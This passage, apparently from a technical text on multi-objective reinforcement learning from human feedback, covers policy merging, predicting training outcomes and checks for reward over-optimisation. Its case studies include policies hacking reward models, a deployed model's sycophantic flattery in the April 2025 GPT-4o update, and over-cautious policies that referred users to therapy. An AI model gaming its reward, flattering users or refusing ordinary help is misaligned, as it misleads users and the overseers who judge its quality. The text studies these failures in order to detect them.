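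Another version puts the weights in the prompt and trains the policy on the matching weighted sum. Each training prompt can carry a different set of weights $w$, and the objective averages over them:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,w}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,w)} \sum_k w_k r_k(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x,w)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Either version needs one trained network and no extra computation for each token. But Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, argue that language models handle small numerical differences in prompts poorly, so a request for 0.6 may produce much the same text as a request for 0.7. Shi and colleagues add that the model is not guaranteed to behave sensibly for combinations missing from the training data. A user could ask for levels of completeness and factuality that no summary of the post can achieve.

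Target scores have one potential advantage over weights. No weights favour summary C over both A and B, but a target of 0.9 on each quality matches C exactly. Whether a model would produce a summary with those scores depends on how many such summaries were in its training data.

### Merging during training and guiding the result

The method of Ghari and colleagues, whose results on Reddit summaries came up earlier, lies between averaging policies and training on a weighted sum. It trains one copy of the policy for each reward, averages the copies every $m$ steps, and restarts them all from the average. When $m = 1$, each copy takes a single gradient step from the same point. With $g_k$ for the gradient of reward $k$ and α for the step size, averaging gives

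$$\sum_k w_k(\theta + \alpha g_k) = \theta + \alpha \sum_k w_k g_k$$

which is one step on the weighted sum. When $m$ equals the whole length of training, the result is a rewarded soup. Ghari and colleagues argue that weighted-sum training may not learn the skills each reward calls for, while policies trained separately may drift too far apart to average well. A moderate $m$ can reduce both problems.

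The proof doesn't give a general best value for $m$, and it assumes a much simpler loss than a language model's. The method also loses most of the flexibility of averaging at the end. Every merge uses the weights, so the developer has to choose them in advance, and the copies have only $m$ steps to diverge after the last merge.

Xie and colleagues keep the balance adjustable. They average policies that were each trained on several rewards instead of one, forming a base model for each user's preferences. As this model writes, they steer it with value models, which estimate from a partial response how well the finished one will score. They found that value models can also be averaged, so one combined value model can represent the user's balance. They report better fronts and closer control than earlier methods. The number of networks running does not grow with the number of qualities, but preparing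 the policies and value models takes more work than plain averaging.

### Predicting a training run

Hamidieh and colleagues use the product formula to predict what reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward. They start with policies already trained on other rewards and define each policy's log-ratio as $\phi_k = \log(\pi_k/\pi_0)$. They score a small set of responses with the new reward, subtract the average for each prompt from the rewards and log-ratios, and choose weights $a_k$ that minimise

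$$\sum_{x,y} \Big(\tilde r(x,y) - \beta \sum_k a_k \tilde\phi_k(x,y)\Big)^2$$

where the tildes mark the centred values. A small penalty on large weights keeps the fit stable. Combining the policies with these weights at generation time gives the prediction.

The method also includes a coverage score to detect cases it cannot handle. The score is the share of variation in the new reward that the log-ratios explain, measured on responses left out of the fit. If the score is low, the existing policies are a poor basis for the prediction, and the developer should train a new policy.

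The researchers tested this mainly on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters. When the new reward was a combination of existing ones, the prediction recovered most of the gain from actual training, and its error was often similar to the difference between two training runs. On mathematics, they predicted the accuracy and response length of policies trained on different combinations of accuracy and length rewards. Twenty policies trained on rewards such as formality and readability varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. This helps explain why existing policies can sometimes approximate one trained on a reward that is not a combination of theirs.

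Some training recipes, including the version of GRPO that Hamidieh and colleagues use, discard the scale of the reward, so a policy trained on a combined reward moves about as far from the starting policy as each specialist does. Averaging the specialists' log-ratios predicts a smaller move because they partly cancel, so Hamidieh and colleagues multiply the combined log-ratio by a constant. The scaled log-ratio predicts the policy that training would produce, including any habit of exploiting the reward model's errors.

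### When to leave the balance open

For $K$ qualities and $M$ different balances, the main methods compare as follows:

| Method | Training runs | Policies run for each token | To change the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on weighted sums | $M$ | 1 | Train again |
| MODPO | $M$, without reinforcement learning | 1 | Train again |
| Averaging parameters | $K$ | 1 | Average again |
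| Combining at generation time | $K$ | $K$ | Change the weights |
| Balance in the prompt | 1 | 1 | Change the prompt |

Setting the balance after training makes most sense when users want different things or the developer does not yet know the right weights. A legal team may want summaries that never go beyond the source, while a news desk may prefer fuller ones and check the details itself. Averaging parameters takes little compute and is a reasonable first choice for a few rewards that do not conflict strongly. If the averaged policy does noticeably worse than expected from the specialist policies, combining the same policies at generation time will show whether averaging is the cause.

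These methods are poorly suited to cases where every response must meet a minimum standard, because most of them at best reproduce a weighted sum, in which a high score on one reward can offset a low score on another. A safety requirement also should not depend on a setting that users can change. If one balance will serve everyone, training directly on that balance avoids the approximations.

A policy trained only for completeness also has no other reward to discourage padding or copying. Wu and colleagues' policy copied long passages when they removed its relevance reward. Averaging can carry this behaviour into the combined policy, so the developer should read each specialist's responses before combining them, and drop or retrain any specialist that has learned to exploit its reward model. If most users then settle on similar weights, the developer can train one more policy directly on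 the sum of the rewards under those weights, and check whether it gives users better responses than the averaged policy.

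## Checking what the policy has learned

A policy's reward can rise without the policy improving, and Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs does not show improvement either. The developer needs evidence from measures that the policy was not trained to optimise. Five checks can provide it: separate reward curves, an outside reward model, a plot of quality against KL divergence, counts of simple features, and human ratings.

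### Plot every reward separately

The developer should plot each reward model's average score during training, next to results on any task with known answers. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics run, the total reward rose while accuracy fell. *ReCode* (2025) describes a milder case in programming. When the reward for the reasoning process was simply added to the total, that reward came close to 1.0 within 50 training steps, while performance on coding problems stagnated. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a policy hacked its helpfulness reward model and got worse at complex reasoning.

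Separating the curves by type of prompt also helps. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. They scored a policy separately on harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, and compared its average scores with those of responses in the preference data. The policy's average was near the top of that range on harmlessness prompts, but well inside it on helpfulness prompts. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

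Scores near the top of the range are also less reliable. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was less accurate when comparing better responses. It picked the preferred response in 74% of test pairs from their early models, 70% of pairs collected with best-of-*n* sampling, and 67% of pairs from trained policies.

Plotting each reward model's score separately shows which rewards the policy is neglecting, but not whether the scores are correct. Every score can rise while the policy exploits every reward model.

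### Score the responses with an outside reward model

To detect such exploitation without collecting new judgements, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They trained policies against models from one half and scored the responses with models from the other. They used seven sizes of both policies and scoring models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

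To give the two reward models a common zero point, the researchers subtracted each one's average score on the same several thousand samples. The models' scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model used for training gave a higher average, and the gap widened as training continued. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the training model's score and an outside model's score as the measure of over-optimisation. It measures only part of it. Write $q$ for a response's true quality, $c$ for an error that both models share, and $u$ for each model's own error:

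$$s_{\text{train}} = q + c + u_{\text{train}} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{eval}} = q + c + u_{\text{eval}}$$

The gap between the training score and the evaluator's score is $u_{\text{train}} - u_{\text{eval}}$, because quality $q$ and shared error $c$ contribute equally to both scores and cancel. Suppose training raises the training score by 3 points, of which 1 is better quality, 1 is shared error and 1 is the training model's own error. If the evaluator's own error doesn't change, its score rises by 2 and the gap is 1. A developer relying on the evaluator sees a gain of 2 points, twice the real improvement in quality.

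An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward model is too lenient because it can learn the same biases. Bai and colleagues trained one model on each half of their data, but both halves contain the same labellers' biases, and they call the test inconclusive because the two models may fail in the same way. PaLM 2, the judge that exposed more reward hacking in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, was not trained on the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues showed it each pair of responses in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority, so that any bias towards the first response would not affect the result.

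A wide gap between the training score and the outside score is good evidence of a problem, but a narrow gap is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Plot quality against distance from the starting policy

Two training runs can change the policy at different speeds, so comparing them at the same step can mislead. Plotting the outside score against KL divergence shows how much quality each run gained for a given amount of change.

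The square root of the KL divergence is a convenient horizontal axis for plotting reward. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly linearly with it for much of training, and suggested why. Suppose training changes the policy by a small amount $\delta$. Nobody has yet optimised the starting policy for this reward, so the reward changes in proportion to $\delta$. The KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it grows in proportion to $\delta^2$. The reward therefore grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. A policy that gains 1 point by a divergence of 4 should gain 2 points by 16 and 3 points by 36.

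A developer can draw this line from the early part of a run and look for the point where the outside score drops below it. If the score turns down, the run has probably reached the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues' curves describe. The training reward cannot replace the outside score on the vertical axis. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual curves of training reward and KL divergence do not show when quality is falling. It cites Gao and colleagues' experiment as evidence, though it wrongly describes their gold score as human preference.

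Checkpoints from a single run are enough to choose a stopping point. To compare methods, however, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each strength of the KL penalty until it had roughly converged. A policy taken partway through a run may score lower than its method could achieve at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, which would make the method look worse than it is.

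A small divergence does not rule out a large change in style. If the starting policy uses lists in 8% of its responses, raising the share to 50% requires a KL divergence of only

$$0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.08} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.92} \approx 0.6$$

which is far below the level that most training runs reach.

### Compare simple features with the preference data

Counting the lists in a policy's outputs would reveal a change in how often it uses them. Eisenstein and colleagues identified suspicious features by hand and wrote a simple measure for each. They used a text pattern to find lists, counted characters for length, and measured copying by the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared, in order, with its source. For factual news summaries, they tracked the share of tokens that were numbers.

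Where preference pairs were available, the policy's average on each measure was plotted during training beside the averages for preferred and rejected responses. If the policy's average is far outside the range between those two, the reward models are probably extrapolating from a weak preference.

For a summariser, the developer might track length, lists, copying and the share of the source's numbers that the summary keeps. For an assistant, the developer might also count refusals, referrals to professionals and apologies. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies.

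People can only count features they have thought of, so someone has to read some responses first. A change is not always a fault, since longer summaries may be padded or may contain points that the old ones left out.

### Have people rate each quality and the whole

Liu and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, though it is expensive and hard to scale. Raters should judge completeness and factuality against the source, and say separately which response they prefer overall. The separate ratings show which qualities got worse as others improved, and the overall preference shows whether readers accept the trade-off. Using different raters for the overall question keeps a general impression from influencing the specific ratings.

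Raters should not know which system wrote which response, and hiding the systems' names may not be enough. Best-of-*n* sampling takes longer than writing a single response, so a delay could reveal the system. Bai and colleagues therefore showed neither response until both were ready.

The researchers also compared crowdworkers' choices with the reward model's predictions by putting both on the Elo scale used in chess. A difference of one point in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The reward model substantially overestimated how much workers would prefer the later policies. Much of the error came from the test prompts. During training, the policy wrote one reply to an existing conversation, whereas in the workers' tests the models wrote every reply from the beginning. The reward model's predictions came considerably closer to the workers' choices when it scored the conversations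 from those tests. A developer should therefore collect ratings on the kind of interaction that users will have.

Length needs separate treatment, because people often prefer longer responses. One method is to fit the ratings with

$$P(\text{new response preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b \log \frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

where $L$ is length and σ is the logistic function. At equal lengths the second term is zero, so $\sigma(a)$ estimates the preference rate without the effect of length. If $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.8$ and the new summaries are 1.5 times as long, people prefer them 67% of the time, but the estimate for equal lengths is 60%. The developer should report both figures, since some of the extra length may hold useful information.

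Small differences take many ratings to detect. Distinguishing a true preference rate of 55% from an even split takes about 780 independent comparisons, for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level.

Human raters also miss errors. Gehrmann cites research in which reinforcement learning produced errors that people found increasingly hard to detect. People rating factuality need the source, enough time and, for specialised subjects, some expertise.

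### When the same kind of model trains and grades

Developers often replace human raters with automatic evaluation metrics. Gehrmann argued in October 2025 that these metrics and reward models are closely related. Both take a text and return a score meant to match human judgement, and both can score a text too highly because it is long or sounds confident. Yet papers in one field rarely cite papers in the other. In his sample of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, such citations made up less than 10% of the total.

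His example is a benchmark of difficult translation pairs, whose creators had tested only language models as judges. He added CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters. For translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It was one point behind the best language model for translations into German, and far behind for Chinese into English, at 59% against 77%. These results support testing specialised metrics, but not assuming they are better.

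Although reward modelling and evaluation overlap, Gehrmann advises the two fields to share methods but keep their models separate, rather than use the best available judge for both. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If an entailment classifier supplies the factuality reward, a higher score from that classifier is evidence that the policy was optimised for the reward, but little evidence that its output is more factual.

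The dependence between a metric and the reward can also be indirect. Researchers commonly use metrics to produce training data for reward models, so a metric that seems independent of the reward may have been used to label the reward model's training data. Before training, a developer should set aside one judge for each quality and check what data and models it was built from.

A reward model has to rank individual responses correctly, while an evaluator may only need to rank whole systems. Gehrmann notes that a model that does one well does not always do the other well. He also cites evidence that a reward model's weak areas predict the quality of the trained policy better than the model's average score does.

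### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI explained what had happened briefly on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and at greater length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

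According to OpenAI's second account, the update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the existing reward signals. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

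The cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that changes which had looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem in combination. It believed these changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed users' votes had probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the weights on the signals or reports a training run without the votes, so how much the votes contributed is unknown.

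Changes that each look harmless could combine in this way. Suppose the original reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the candid answer 0.6 ahead, but all three together leave it 0.2 behind.

OpenAI tested the combined model with users, but these trials were poorly suited to finding this fault. Among other things, they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, a kind of feedback the update had just begun to use as a reward. Good results therefore partly reflected the model's training to win such votes. Expert testers provided a more independent check, but the company overruled them.

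OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, on the Sunday night and began the full rollback on Monday. OpenAI then promised to:

- block releases over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early.

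OpenAI also said that it was revising its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### A habit that spread from one personality

A later case is less serious, but the evidence about its cause is stronger. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and investigators found the word concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

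OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a separate reward. Investigators compared how the reward signals scored responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it.

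OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from one setting to the other, and that reusing the models' responses as fine-tuning data could have reinforced it. The company found many examples of the habit in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the habit too. Restricting a reward to certain prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that its effects will stay limited to those prompts. Complaints from users and staff prompted the investigation, not a collapse in test scores, and OpenAI traced the cause by counting words and checking the reward signals.

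### From symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The total reward rises but one reward falls | An easier reward dominates, or two qualities conflict | Read the responses that lost most on the falling reward |
| The training reward rises but an outside model's score doesn't | The policy exploits errors specific to the training model | Have people compare checkpoints from before and after the scores separate |
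| Both scores rise but people see no improvement | The models share an error, or the test prompts differ from real use | Count simple features, and score the conversations that people rated |
| Length, lists or copying far exceed their levels in the preference data | The reward models extrapolate from a weak preference | Compare people's preferences at equal length |
| People's preference disappears at equal length | The policy pads its responses, or the added length holds useful content | Have people rate completeness and relevance |
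| Users' votes are good but expert testers are uneasy | The votes also supplied a reward, or no test covers the fault | Write a test for the experts' complaint before release |
| A habit from one setting appears in others | A reward meant for some prompts has affected the whole policy | Score matched responses with and without the habit under each reward |
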